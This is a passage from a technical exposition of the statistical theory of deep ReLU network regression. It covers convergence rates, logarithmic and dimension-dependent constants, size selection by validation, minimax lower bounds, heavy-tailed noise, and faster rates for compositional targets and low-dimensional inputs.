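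where e is the base of the natural logarithm and ≍ means equal up to constant factors. If we limit the number of binary digits per weight to k instead, the condition is

N²k ≍ n^(d/(2β+d)).

A network of fixed depth has about N² weights, so N²k in the second condition is the total number of bits needed to write the network down, which limits its capacity. The sample size fixes this total, but we can divide the bits among many coarse weights or a few precise ones.

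When β = 1, d = 2 and n = 10^6, the right-hand side is 1,000. Ignoring constants, we can use a width of 22 with two bits per weight, so that every weight is −1, 0 or 1, or a width of 7, the smallest the theorem allows, with 20 bits per weight. If we limit the size of the weights rather than their precision, the options run from a width of 16 with weights of at most 1 to a width of 7 with weights up to about 40 million. The narrow networks soon become impractical as the sample grows. With a hundred times more data, a network of width 7 would need about 200 bits per weight.

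The risk has the same order all along these curves, so exchanging width for bits adds flexibility but does not improve accuracy. The exchange also depends on fine details of the activation. Li and colleagues show that adding a hundredth of their activation to the ReLU changes it by at most 0.01 everywhere, yet still allows width to be exchanged for bits, because large weights can magnify the tiny oscillation.

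### The logarithmic factors

Until recently, nearly every theorem of this kind had the right exponent multiplied by some power of log n. At n = 10^6 the natural logarithm is 13.8, and its powers are large:

| Result | Targets | Networks | Factor on the rate | Factor at n = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt-Hieber | all β and d | sparse, depth of order log n | (log n)³ | 2,600 |
| Kohler and Langer | all β and d | fully connected | (log n)⁶ | 7 million |
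| Jiao and colleagues | all β and d | fully connected, fixed width or depth | (log n)⁸ | 1.3 billion |
| Ou and Bölcskei | β = d = 1 | fixed width | none | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | β ≤ 1 | special activation, fixed depth | none | 1 |
| Nagler | all β and d | ReLU, wide or deep | none | 1 |

For β = 2 and d = 4, the rate is n^(−1/2). If the constant factors were all 1, the bound with (log n)³ would fall below 1 only after about 24 million observations, and the bound with (log n)⁶ only after about 10^20.

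In Schmidt-Hieber's bound, the estimation term is roughly the number of active weights times the depth times a logarithmic factor, divided by n. His networks approximate the target on about n^(d/(2β+d)) cells, with about log n active weights per cell. The depth is also of order log n, so the estimation term contains three logarithmic factors.

Kohler and Langer let the weights grow and measured complexity by the pseudo-dimension, which is at most of order WL log W. Their wide networks have a depth of order log n, so W and L each contribute one logarithmic factor, and log W contributes a third. Converting the pseudo-dimension into a covering number adds a fourth. The last two arise because they clipped the output at a multiple of log n rather than at 1, and the estimation bound grows with the square of the clipping level.

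Ou and Bölcskei removed all six logarithmic factors for Lipschitz functions of one variable. Their approximating networks have no weight above 1, which let them count rounded networks instead of using the pseudo-dimension. They say the argument extends to Lipschitz functions of d variables, but do not give the details. Li and colleagues list an earlier ReLU estimator based on splines that also reached the rate without logarithms, although its guarantee holds with high probability rather than for the average risk.

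Much of the logarithmic loss could already be avoided with ordinary ReLU networks whose depth does not grow with n. Li and colleagues show that for β ≤ 1, such networks lose only a factor of (log n)^(2β/(2β+d)), which is 3.7 for β = 1, d = 2 and a million observations. The loss arises because the networks have an error of order N^(−2β/d) but a capacity of order N² log n, which is larger by a factor of log n than the accuracy justifies.

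Nagler's approximation theorem closes this last gap for every β and d, and the regression theorem follows by substitution. Choose N and L so that N²L² log N is of order n^(d/(2β+d)), and clip the networks to [−1, 1]. Suppose that the noise is normal and that the training loss of f̂ is within n^(−2β/(2β+d)) of the lowest in the class. Then for every target in the Hölder ball and every distribution of the inputs on the cube,

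E(f̂(X) − f₀(X))² ≤ C · n^(−2β/(2β+d)),

where C depends only on β, d and the noise variance. In the running example, the training loss has to be within about 0.001 of its minimum. Any split between width and depth will do, including a fixed depth or a fixed width, as long as the constants in the network's size are large enough.

The theorem determines the order of the risk but does not give a better numerical bound at realistic sample sizes. Its proof uses Ou and Bölcskei's oracle inequality, whose multiplier of 3,600 already exceeds (log n)³ at n = 10^6.

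### Constants that grow with the dimension

The constants also depend on d, and this can matter more than the logarithms. Suppose that the approximation error is C · V^(−β/d). Minimizing C²V^(−2β/d) + V/n gives a risk of order

C^(2d/(2β+d)) · n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

To reach a given risk, we therefore need C^(d/β) times as many observations as with C = 1. With C = 10 and β = 2, we need 100 times as many at d = 4 and 10^10 times as many at d = 20.

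In many of the older constructions, C grows exponentially with d. This concerned Jiao and colleagues because d is very large in some applications, such as a genomic data set with 801 samples and 20,531 variables. By counting the partial derivatives in the Taylor polynomials more carefully, they proved a bound whose constant grows as a power of d. For β = 2 the constant is 72d², compared with 5,376 · 3^d in the earlier theorem by Lu and coauthors that they improve on.

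| d | Constant 72d² | Constant 5,376 · 3^d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,152 | 440,000 |
| 10 | 7,200 | 320 million |
| 100 | 720,000 | 3 × 10^51 |

Nagler's constants are also polynomial in d. But the required sample grows like C^(d/β), so even a polynomial constant has an exponential effect. With d = 10 and β = 2, C = 72d² is 7,200, and the bound requires 7,200⁵, or about 2 × 10^19, times as much data as it would with C = 1. For the genomic data, 72d² is about 30 billion. These constants come from upper bounds, and the true ones may be far smaller.

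The network sizes contain such constants too. For β = 2 and d = 4, the smallest network covered by the theorem of Jiao and colleagues has a width of 7,296 and 252 hidden layers, or about 13 billion parameters. Their estimation term is roughly the number of parameters times the depth times a logarithm, divided by n, all multiplied by a further factor of (log n)⁵. At n = 10^6, it is more than 70 million even without that last factor. The excess risk of a clipped network is never above 4, so the bound is uninformative at this sample size. These theorems show how the best size changes with n, but we have to choose the actual width and depth some other way.

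### Choosing the size without knowing β

The best V depends on β, which we do not know for real data, and a wrong guess can make the error bound much larger. Suppose β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10^6. If we assume β = 1, we choose V = 10,000, and if we assume β = 4, we choose V = 100. Either way, the bound is about 0.01 instead of the 0.001 we would get with the correct β.

The usual solution is validation. We fit networks of several sizes on half of the data, compute their average squared errors on the other half, and keep the network with the lowest error. If each capacity is double the previous one, 20 sizes cover the range from 1 to a million, and one of them lies between the best V and twice the best V. At that size, the approximation term is no larger than at the optimum, and the estimation term is at most twice as large.

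The oracle inequality shows that validation finds a network nearly as good as this one. Once we have fitted the networks on the first half, they form a fixed list of 20 functions as far as the second half is concerned. Picking the lowest validation error is empirical risk minimization over that list. The covering number of 20 functions is at most 20, so up to a constant factor, the risk of the chosen network is at most

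(lowest risk on the list) + (log 20 + 1)/(n/2).

With a million observations, the second term is 0.000008. Choosing a network by validation therefore attains the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) up to a constant for every β, provided that the candidates include networks suited to that smoothness and that we train them well enough. We don't need to know β, and validation adds no logarithmic factor. Training on only half of the data multiplies the rate by at most 2.

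The proven constants are again pessimistic. With noise variance 1, Li and colleagues' version of the inequality turns 0.000008 into about 0.001, as large as the risk we hope to achieve. A direct calculation is more reassuring for, say, two of the networks with excess risks of 0.001 and 0.002. Their root-mean-square distances from f₀ are 0.032 and 0.045, so they are at most 0.077 from each other. The noise then gives the difference between their validation errors a standard deviation of at most 2 × 0.077/√500,000, or about 0.0002. The true difference of 0.001 is more than four times as large, so we would rarely choose the wrong network.

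However, we cannot determine the size of the excess risk from the validation error. The validation error estimates the noise variance plus the excess risk, and with standard normal noise its standard deviation is about 0.002, which is larger than the excess risk. We can still rank the networks because the same noise enters all their validation errors, and most of it cancels when we compare two of them.

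The penalty grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of candidates M. Going from 20 candidates to 10,000 combinations of width, depth and training time raises log M + 1 from 4.0 to 10.2. But we have to fix the list before looking at the validation data, because the guarantee no longer applies if we design new candidates in response to earlier validation results.

The alternative is to train on all the data and choose the size that minimizes

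training loss + λV/n.

Without the second term, we would always choose the largest network, because it fits the noise best. Fitting the noise can lower the training loss by an amount of order γ²V/n, so λ has to be at least a suitable multiple of γ². A union bound over the sizes then gives a similar guarantee. For every β, the risk is at most a constant times the lowest value of V^(−2β/d) + λV/n over all sizes considered. Andrew Barron analysed a penalty of this type for networks with one hidden layer in 1994.

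λ is hard to choose. If it is too small, we select networks that fit noise. The values from the proofs are safe but far too large. If λ is 100 times larger than it needs to be, we choose V as if we had only 10,000 observations, which in the running example means V = 100 and a risk of about 0.01. We also need to know γ² and the constant in the formula for V. The penalty on each network depends on the full capacity of its class, even if training reaches only a small part of it. Validation avoids this problem because it measures the error of the networks we trained.

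## Lower bounds: when the rate cannot be improved

A ReLU network of the right size, trained well enough, has an excess risk of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Papers often call such a rate "tight", which can mean any of the following:

- No estimator has a faster rate over the whole class of targets.
- This estimator has no faster rate, whatever others achieve.
- This method of proof gives no faster rate for the estimator.

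Each claim implies the next, but not the reverse. An estimator may do better than a particular proof shows, and another estimator may do better still. Schmidt-Hieber's bound contains a factor of (log n)³, which he suspected came from his proof. Nagler later proved a bound with the same exponent and no logarithms for fully connected networks. Ou and Bölcskei's matching lower bound on covering numbers is a claim about method. It shows that counting the same networks more carefully cannot reduce the order of V, but it does not show that a fitted network has an estimation error of V/n.

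### Bumps that the noise hides

To prove that no estimator beats the rate, we reuse the bumps from the entropy count. Each of the h^(−d) cells of side h contains one bump, which points up or down and has height of order h^β. An estimator that has small error for every function in the ball must get most of these directions right.

If the inputs are evenly spread, a cell contains about n·h^d data points, and only these carry information about its bump. The average of their noise terms has standard deviation γ/√(n·h^d). The bump is clearly visible only if its height is well above this standard deviation, so n·h^(2β+d) must be well above γ².

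With β = 2, d = 4, γ = 1 and a million observations, choosing h so that n·h^(2β+d) = 1 gives about 1,000 cells with 1,000 points each. The height of the bumps and the standard deviation of the averaged noise in a cell are both 0.032. Even if the bumps were flat, so that every point in the cell counted fully, the best guess of a bump's direction would be wrong 16% of the time. An estimate that hedges between the two directions would still have a mean squared error of at least 45% of the squared height. So the excess risk is of order h^(2β), which is 0.001 here.

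Fano's inequality turns this into a proof for the whole function. Suppose that one of M candidate functions, all equally likely, generated the data. Any rule for guessing which one it was fails with probability at least

1 − (I + log 2)/log M,

where I is the information that the data carry about the answer. As *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* (2021) explains, this converts estimation into a classification problem with M classes.

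We use only some of the bump patterns as candidates, because some pairs differ in only one cell and confusing them would barely increase the error. By the Varshamov–Gilbert bound from coding theory, there are at least 2^(h^(−d)/8) patterns, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of the cells. With these as candidates, log M is at least about 0.087·h^(−d). For normal noise, I is at most n/(2γ²) times the largest squared distance between two candidates, so it is at most of order n·h^(2β)/γ². The ratio of I to log M is therefore at most of order n·h^(2β+d)/γ². If we choose h so that this ratio is small enough, every guessing rule fails about half the time or more.

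We can use any estimator f̂ to guess the true function by picking the candidate closest to f̂. When the guess is wrong, the distance from f̂ to the true function is at least half the smallest distance between candidates. The squared distances between candidates are at least of order h^(2β), so the worst-case risk of every estimator is at least a constant times h^(2β). With h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), this lower bound is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

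Schmidt-Hieber's version of this proof, which also covers composite targets, assumes that the density of the inputs lies between two positive constants on the cube. Without a condition like this, the bumps might lie where no inputs fall, and estimating them wrongly would not increase the error.

The constants depend on β, so for very smooth targets the rate can take more data to appear. For functions of one variable, *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* shows that the exponent for smoothness β applies only once n/γ² exceeds β^(2β+1), which is 32 for β = 2, about 260,000 for β = 4 and 49 million for β = 5. With less data, the best estimator exploits only a lower degree of smoothness.

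### Entropy alone fixes the rate

The bumps are specific to the Hölder ball, but the lower bound can be derived from the ball's metric entropy alone. Let H(κ) be the metric entropy of a bounded class of targets at resolution κ, in root-mean-square distance. If κ solves κ² = H(κ)/n, no estimator has a worst-case risk of smaller order than κ². Han (2019), in *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions*, credits this result to Lucien Birgé (1983) and to Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron (1999).

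The difficulty is to bound I. The bump patterns were all close together, which kept I small. For candidates scattered over the whole class, the largest squared distance does not shrink with n, and the bound on I becomes useless. Yang and Barron instead cover the class with a list of functions at resolution κ. Finding the right entry on the list takes at most H(κ) units of information, and the data add at most nκ²/(2γ²) about where the target lies relative to that entry. So

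I ≤ H(κ) + nκ²/(2γ²).

When κ² = H(κ)/n, both terms are of order H(κ). We take as candidates the largest possible set of functions with pairwise distances above r, so log M is at least H(r). For β = 2 and d = 4, the entropy is of order r^(−2), so halving r quadruples it. If r is a small enough fraction of κ, log M is therefore well above I, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of order r², which is also of order κ².

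This equation also gave the upper bound for empirical risk minimization over a class of matching entropy, so the entropy of the target class determines the best possible rate of learning, up to constants.

### Heavy-tailed noise

A lower bound for network estimators in particular is most useful when it lies above the minimax rate, because it then reveals a weakness of the method. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2022), in *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?*, found such a weakness. They assume only that the noise has a finite p-th moment for some p ≥ 2, which allows far more extreme values than a normal distribution. The estimation term for least squares then rises from V/n to (V/n)^(1−1/p), up to logarithmic factors, and they proved a matching lower bound. Huber loss does better but also falls short of the rate for normal noise. For β = 2 and d = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms, the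 rates are:

| Noise | Loss | Rate | Risk at n = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | squared | n^(−0.50) | 0.001 |
| Finite fourth moment | squared | n^(−0.43) | 0.0027 |
| Finite fourth moment | Huber | n^(−0.46) | 0.0017 |
| Finite variance only | squared | n^(−0.33) | 0.010 |
| Finite variance only | Huber | n^(−0.40) | 0.004 |

The proof constructs an inaccurate network that fits the data better than the true function f₀. Let f₀ be zero, and let the noise be ±100 with a total probability of 1/10,000 and zero otherwise. The noise has variance 1, and a sample of a million contains about 100 outliers. Consider a network that equals 0.14 almost everywhere but has a narrow spike to +1 or −1 at each outlier, matching its sign. Each spike reduces a squared error from 10,000 to 9,801, and together the spikes lower the training loss by about 0.0199. The error of 0.14 everywhere else raises it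 by only 0.0196. The network therefore has a lower training loss than f₀ but an excess risk of about 0.02. Fan and colleagues show that networks can produce roughly N²L² such spikes.

The bad network in this example is not the empirical risk minimizer, because a network with the same spikes that equals zero elsewhere would have a lower training loss. The lower bound therefore concerns the worst network whose training loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum. Fan and colleagues believe that this limitation is an artifact of their proof, and their upper bound allows a tolerance of the same order.

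The slow rate comes from the networks, not from the regression problem itself. The bias and variance calculation for the regressogram used only the variance of the noise, so for β ≤ 1 that crude method keeps the minimax rate when p = 2. Fan and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Kuchibhotla and Patra that least squares over the Hölder ball keeps the minimax rate if p ≥ 2 + d/β, because smooth functions cannot have narrow spikes. If the noise is symmetric, networks fitted with Huber loss and a fixed threshold recover the rate for normal noise, up to logarithms, whereas networks fitted with squared loss do not.

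### The floor for a fixed architecture

When the target is itself a network of known architecture, Deng and colleagues proved that the error of any estimator has a lower bound of about γ²(W − H)/n, where H is the number of hidden units. Their upper bound for least squares also depends on W − H.

This lower bound holds as n goes to infinity with the architecture fixed. It does not prove that V/n is unavoidable for networks that grow with the sample, because V exceeds the number of parameters by a factor of order L log N.

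### Fitting the whole Hölder ball

Since the target lies in the Hölder ball, we could minimize the training loss over the ball itself instead of over networks, which would eliminate approximation error. For β > d/2, the risk then falls at the minimax rate. For β < d/2, the general theory guarantees only the slower rate n^(−β/d). With β = 1 and d = 4, the exponent drops from 1/3 to 1/4. According to *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Kur and Rakhlin, 2021), some classes with the same entropy as the Hölder ball reach the minimax rate and others only the slower one, so entropy alone does not determine how well empirical risk minimization performs.

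The threshold at d/2 comes from how well bumps can fit noise. If we point each bump of width h in the direction of the average noise in its cell, the function's fit to the noise improves by about

h^β · γ/√(n·h^d) = γ · h^(β−d/2)/√n.

For β > d/2, the widest bumps contribute most. For β < d/2, the contribution grows as the bumps get narrower, until each cell contains a single data point, where h = n^(−1/d) and the contribution is of order n^(−β/d).

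These bumps add little error by themselves, because their squared height is only n^(−2β/d). They cause a larger error when the class contains them only in functions at some distance from f₀. Suppose that β = 1, d = 4 and f₀ = 0, with standard normal noise and one input at the centre of each of a million cells. The class contains f₀ and every function that equals 0.15 plus a bump of height 0.016, up or down, in each cell. Choosing the direction of each bump to match the noise lowers the training loss by about 0.025, while the 0.15 offset and the bumps themselves raise it by 0.023. Empirical risk minimization therefore selects one of these functions instead of f₀ and has an excess risk of about 0.023. A much simpler rule predicts 0 if the average of the Yᵢ is below 0.075 and 0.15 otherwise. Its excess risk is at most about 0.0003, whichever function in the class is the target.

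The error in this example is almost all bias, because the predictions are close to 0.15 in practically every sample. Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin (2023), in *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved more generally that, under mild assumptions, the variance of empirical risk minimization attains the minimax rate, so if the method is suboptimal, it is because of its bias.

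Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart gave the original example of a suboptimal empirical risk minimizer in 1993. Their class was also artificial. Han describes it as a modified Hölder class on [0,1] with smoothness below 1/2, so the example does not prove that empirical risk minimization is suboptimal on the unmodified ball. A more natural case is the class of convex functions on the cube with slopes of at most 1. For d ≥ 5, Kur and Rakhlin report that least squares has a worst-case risk of order n^(−2/d), while the minimax rate is n^(−4/(d+4)). At d = 10, the rates are about n^(−0.20) and n^(−0.29).

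Least squares is near-optimal over some other rich classes. For functions that increase in every variable, it is optimal up to logarithmic factors in any dimension. Han's explanation is that sets, rather than general functions, determine the complexity of the class. *Optimality of Maximum Likelihood for Log-Concave Density Estimation and Bounded Convex Regression* (2019) says that researchers were still settling such questions case by case, without a general criterion.

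Networks of limited size avoid the problem. For β = 1, d = 4 and a million observations, the best capacity is about 10,000, so the class cannot fit a separate bump to every data point. Its entropy also grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, whereas the ball's grows as a power of 1/ε. This is why the oracle inequality gives ε² + V/n without requiring β > d/2. Statisticians call a restricted class that grows with the sample a sieve. Han points out that even a finite list of well-separated functions from the ball would typically restore the optimal rate.

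### Bias and variance cannot both be small

The success of very large networks has led some researchers to doubt that we must trade bias against variance at all. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off*, proved that for standard problems no method escapes the trade-off. Their simplest result concerns the value of f₀ at a single point x₀ in an idealized one-variable regression, where we observe the whole curve plus white noise at a level that corresponds to n observations. On a Hölder ball with radius above 1, every estimator whose bias stays below 1 satisfies

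(largest absolute bias)^(1/β) × (largest variance) ≥ c/n.

For β ≤ 1, a plain average over a window of half-width h has a bias of at most order h^β and a variance of 1/(2nh), so it attains this limit up to a constant. With β = 1 and n = 10^6, the total squared error is smallest when the bias is about 0.01 and the variance is about 0.0001. Reducing the bias to 0.001 would raise the variance to at least order 0.001 and make the total squared error about five times larger.

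The proof again uses a bump at x₀, here the difference between two functions. If the estimator has little bias, its average values for the two functions must differ by an amount D close to the bump's height. But if the bump is small, the two functions produce nearly the same data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance is then at least D²/(exp(nδ²) − 1), where δ² is the integrated squared difference between the functions. At nδ² = 1, this bound is about 0.58·D².

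Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber proved that if an estimator's bias is of the optimal order, its variance must be large for every function well inside the ball, not just for the worst one. They also proved a trade-off between the squared bias and variance of the whole fitted function, and *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation* (2023) stresses that fitting overparametrized models does not overcome it.

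This does not mean that bias and variance must be equal. In some problems where most of the unknown parameters are zero, an estimator can attain the minimax rate with a variance of smaller order than its squared bias. It also does not mean that we can determine the bias and variance of a very large network by counting its parameters.

### From statistical limits to approximation limits

A lower bound on risk also limits how well networks can approximate functions, even though approximation involves no data. Suppose that networks of capacity V approximated every function in the Hölder ball to within ε. By the oracle inequality, empirical risk minimization would have a worst-case risk of at most C(ε² + V/n), and by the minimax bound this must be at least c·n^(−2β/(2β+d)). So

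c·n^(−2β/(2β+d)) ≤ C(ε² + V/n).

There is no actual sample here, so we can choose n freely. If n is a small enough multiple of ε^(−(2β+d)/β), the left side is at least 2Cε². Then V/n must be at least ε², and V must be at least of order

n·ε² ≈ ε^(−d/β).

For β = 2, d = 4 and ε = 0.1, we choose n of order 10,000 and find that V must be at least of order 100.

Schmidt-Hieber states the result for sparse networks. For small ε, if the number of active weights is below a constant times ε^(−d/β)/(L log(1/ε)), some function in the ball is at least ε away from every such network.

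Comparing the entropy of the ball with that of the networks gave the same limit more directly, but the statistical argument works for any class of targets with a known minimax rate. Fan and colleagues used it for networks with weights of any size. They showed that, for uniformly distributed inputs, some function in the Hölder ball has a root-mean-square distance of at least order (N²L²(log NL)^5)^(−β/d) from every such network. The proof relies on Kohler and Langer's regression bound, so logarithmic factors lost in that bound carry over to this one.

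### Particular targets

The minimax rate describes the risk for the worst target at each sample size n, and that target changes with n. The bumps used to prove the lower bound get smaller and more numerous as n grows, so the bound does not apply to any fixed function. For a fixed target, the risk can fall much faster.

When f₀(x) = x₁² and d = 4, a network of fixed width can approximate f₀ to within 1/√n with about log n layers, so V is of order (log n)² and the risk is at most of order (log n)²/n. With a million observations, and ignoring constants, this bound is about 0.0002, compared with 0.001 for the worst function in the ball with β = 2. Validation would find a suitable network size even if we didn't know that the target was easy.

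Least squares over a large class can sometimes learn a simple target faster than the general rate for that class. For convex functions, the general rate is n^(−4/(d+4)), or n^(−1/2) at d = 4. If the target is convex and consists of k linear pieces, however, least squares over all convex functions with slopes of at most 1 has a risk of about k/n for d ≤ 4, up to logarithmic factors.

Kur and Rakhlin showed that this kind of adaptation has limits. When the inputs are fixed in advance, least squares over a bounded convex class has error at least of order w² at those inputs, whatever the target, where w measures how well functions in the class can fit pure noise. For the Hölder ball with β < d/2, the tiny bumps make w at least of order n^(−β/d). So with β = 1 and d = 4, least squares over the whole ball has error at least of order n^(−1/2), even if the target is zero everywhere.

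With random inputs, the error at new points can be smaller than w², but only if the functions very close to the target can fit noise almost as well as the whole class can. Otherwise, least squares selects a function farther from the target that fits the noise better.

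## Assumptions on the target and data that give faster rates

The rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) is optimal for the Hölder ball, so a faster rate requires an assumption that rules out the ball's worst functions or changes where the inputs fall. Most such assumptions improve the approximation term V^(−2β/d), because a network of the same capacity gets closer to the target. In classification, an assumption about how often the labels are ambiguous also improves the estimation term. (Smoothness measured by the Fourier transform is another option, mostly for networks with one hidden layer.)

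### Targets composed of simpler functions

The function f₀(x) = g(u(x₁, x₂), v(x₃, x₄)) has four inputs, but none of the functions u, v and g has more than two. Schmidt-Hieber assumes that the target has this kind of structure:

f₀ = g_J ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀,

which means that we apply g₀ to the inputs, g₁ to the result, and so on. A stage gᵢ may output several numbers. Each of them is a function of at most tᵢ variables with Hölder smoothness βᵢ.

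An error in an early stage passes through all the later ones. A Lipschitz function multiplies it by at most a constant, but a function with smoothness 1/2, such as the square root, can turn an error of 0.0001 into one of 0.01. The effective smoothness of stage i accounts for this:

βᵢ* = βᵢ · min(βᵢ₊₁, 1) · … · min(β_J, 1).

Later functions with smoothness above 1 leave βᵢ* unchanged, since even a very smooth function can pass an error on at full size.

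To approximate f₀, we build a network of capacity V for each component and connect them. The error in stage i then adds at most order V^(−βᵢ*/tᵢ) to the error of the output. The number of components does not grow with n, so the estimation term is still of order V/n. Balancing the two gives

φ = max over i of n^(−2βᵢ*/(2βᵢ*+tᵢ)).

The slowest stage sets the rate, and d appears in it only if some component depends on all d inputs. Schmidt-Hieber proved that sparse networks with a depth of order log n achieve a rate of φ · (log n)³ if the training loss comes close enough to its minimum.

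Suppose an inner function of four variables has smoothness 2 and an outer function of one variable has smoothness 1/2. The inner function's effective smoothness is 1, so its rate exponent is 2/6 ≈ 0.33. The outer function's exponent is 0.5, so the inner function sets the rate. With a million observations, the risk is of order 0.01. If the outer function were Lipschitz, the inner function's effective smoothness would be 2 and the risk would be of order 0.001.

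A function can have many representations of this form, and we may use whichever gives the fastest rate. Treating f₀ as a single stage gives the ordinary rate. Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function on the cube is a composition of one-variable functions and additions. But these one-variable functions can be very rough, so the restrictive assumption is that the components are smooth.

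No estimator can achieve a faster rate than φ over the whole class if the input density meets the same condition as in the earlier lower bound and no component uses more variables than the number of inputs to f₀ or to any earlier stage. Schmidt-Hieber's proof puts the bumps from that bound into the slowest stage. The earlier stages pass their inputs on unchanged, and the later ones raise the bumps to powers of at most 1, which changes their height from h^β to h^(β*). The rest of the argument is the same, with β* and t in place of β and d.

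Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023), in *Correction to "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"*, which appeared in 2024, changed the depth condition in the upper bound. Originally, L had to be at least the sum over all stages of log₂(4 max(tᵢ, βᵢ)) · log₂ n. The corrected condition multiplies each term of this sum by

(βᵢ + tᵢ)/(2βᵢ* + tᵢ).

If the later stages leave more than half of the smoothness βᵢ, this factor is below 1 and a shallower network is enough. If they leave less than half, the factor is above 1, because the original depth did not make the network's multiplications accurate enough. The rate did not change.

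The theorem also requires sparse networks, but Kohler and Langer proved a similar result for fully connected networks, with a factor of (log n)⁶. They assume every component is Lipschitz, so βᵢ* = βᵢ. Nagler's approximation theorem should remove the logarithms here too. If we approximate the components with Nagler's networks, the combined network has capacity of order V and error of order V^(−β*/t), with no logarithm in either, so the oracle inequality gives φ.

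### An additive target with ten inputs

Let f₀(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₀(x₁₀), where every fᵢ has smoothness 2. The first stage computes ten functions of one variable each, so its exponent is 4/5 = 0.8. The second stage adds the results. It depends on ten variables, but addition is infinitely smooth, so we can assign it any smoothness. With smoothness 20, its exponent is 40/50 = 0.8, so it does not slow the rate. For general functions of ten variables with smoothness 2, the exponent is 4/14 = 0.29. Cutting the risk tenfold takes about 18 times as much data for the additive function and about 3,200 times as much for a general one.

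With a million observations, and ignoring constants, the risk falls from 0.019 to 0.000016. The second figure is too low because it doesn't account for having to learn ten functions. If each has a network of capacity u, the estimation term is 10u/n. At worst, the ten approximation errors of u^(−2) add up, giving a squared error of 100u^(−4). The sum of the two terms reaches its minimum of about 0.0004 at u ≈ 33. This is about 25 times 0.000016 but still more than 40 times smaller than 0.019.

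Schmidt-Hieber extends the result to two related classes. A generalized additive model applies an unknown function h to the sum, which adds one more stage with t = 1. If h has smoothness γ, the exponent is the smaller of 2β*/(2β*+1) and 2γ/(2γ+1), where β* = β · min(γ, 1). For a sum of a fixed number of products of one-variable functions, the exponent is again 2β/(2β+1) in any dimension.

If we know that the target is additive, we can attain the same exponent without a network by fitting one spline per input, as Stone showed in 1985. The advantage of networks is that the same class also approximates targets with other structures well, so we do not have to specify the structure in advance.

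### Wavelet estimators on the same targets

Some general-purpose methods do not benefit from composition. For targets of the form f₀(x) = h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has smoothness β ≤ 1, networks reach the rate n^(−2β/(2β+1)) up to logarithmic factors. Schmidt-Hieber proved that a wavelet series estimator cannot converge faster than n^(−2β/(2β+d)) on this class, whichever set of coefficients it keeps.

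The target varies in only one direction, but each wavelet is concentrated in a small region of the cube, so it takes a great many of them to describe one ripple. At scale 2^(−j) there are about 2^(jd) wavelets. For a suitable h, a fixed fraction of their coefficients have squares of order 2^(−j(2β+d)). As in the earlier wavelet calculation, each one costs at least 1/n if we estimate it and its own square if we leave it out. We now pick the scale at which the square is about 1/n. Then 2^(jd) is n^(d/(2β+d)), and whatever we do, the risk is at least of order

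n^(d/(2β+d)) · 1/n = n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

For β = 1, d = 10 and a million observations, the number of coefficients is about 100,000 and the risk is of order 0.1, compared with 0.0001 at the network rate.

The slow rate comes from the choice of wavelets, not the difficulty of the target. A regressogram whose cells are slabs, each covering a narrow range of x₁ + … + x₁₀, would also reach the fast rate. But we would have to know the right sum beforehand, whereas a network can learn it by adjusting its first-layer weights.

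### Inputs that fill only part of the cube

The assumptions so far concern the target. We can also assume that the inputs lie on a set of much lower dimension than d. For example, the pixels of a handwritten digit cannot vary independently if the image is to remain a digit.

Suppose that about h^(−t) cells of side h are enough to cover the set on which the inputs fall. The Minkowski dimension is, roughly, the exponent t for which this holds as h shrinks. It is 1 for a curve and 2 for a surface, and it can be fractional for irregular sets. Excess risk ignores errors where no inputs fall, so a network needs to store coefficients only for the occupied cells. The approximation error becomes V^(−β/t), the estimation term stays at V/n, and the rate is

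n^(−2β/(2β+t)).

Ryumei Nakada and Masaaki Imaizumi proved this for ReLU networks in 2020, up to logarithmic factors and for any t above the Minkowski dimension. Jiao and colleagues obtained a similar bound with different architectures. For inputs on a smooth surface, or manifold, of dimension t, they reached the rate above up to a logarithmic factor, and their constant grows only linearly with d.

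Real measurements contain noise, so at best they lie near a manifold. Jiao and colleagues prove a weaker rate for this case, with t log d in place of t. They project the inputs onto about t log d coordinates, enough to nearly preserve the distances between points of the manifold. The table compares the exponents for β = 2, ignoring the constant in front of t log d.

| Inputs | Any position | Near the manifold | On the manifold |
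|---|---|---|---|
| d = 784, t = 5 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| d = 20, t = 5 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| d = 20, t = 10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

In the last row, t log d is 30, which is more than d, so the result for inputs near a manifold is worse than the one that assumes nothing about the inputs.

How close the inputs must be to a low-dimensional surface to give the faster rate depends on the sample size. If we fit a polynomial in each occupied cell and the inputs lie within a distance ρ of a t-dimensional surface, the number of occupied cells is still of order h^(−t) as long as ρ is smaller than the cell width h, and the rate is the same as for ρ = 0. The best h is n^(−1/(2β+t)). For β = 2, t = 2 and a million observations, this is 0.1, so inputs within 0.05 of the surface are close enough. At about 64 million observations, h reaches 0.05. With more observations, the cells are small enough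 to divide the layer of inputs around the surface, and the risk falls at the slower d-dimensional rate.

This assumption helps simpler methods just as much. A regressogram has a variance of about γ²/(n · P(cell)) in each cell. Weighting by the cell's probability leaves γ²/n per cell, so the total is γ²/n times the number of occupied cells, which is of order h^(−t) for cells of width h. For β ≤ 1, the risk is therefore of order h^(2β) + h^(−t)/n, and the regressogram attains the t-dimensional rate. We can choose h by validation, without knowing t or where the surface lies.

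### Uneven smoothness

A Hölder ball requires the same smoothness everywhere, but many functions are smooth except in a few places. The brightness of a photograph, for example, jumps at the edges of objects. Besov classes allow for such functions. Roughly, they measure how much a function changes over a distance h by averaging the p-th powers of the changes and taking the p-th root. The Hölder condition uses the largest change, which corresponds to p = ∞.

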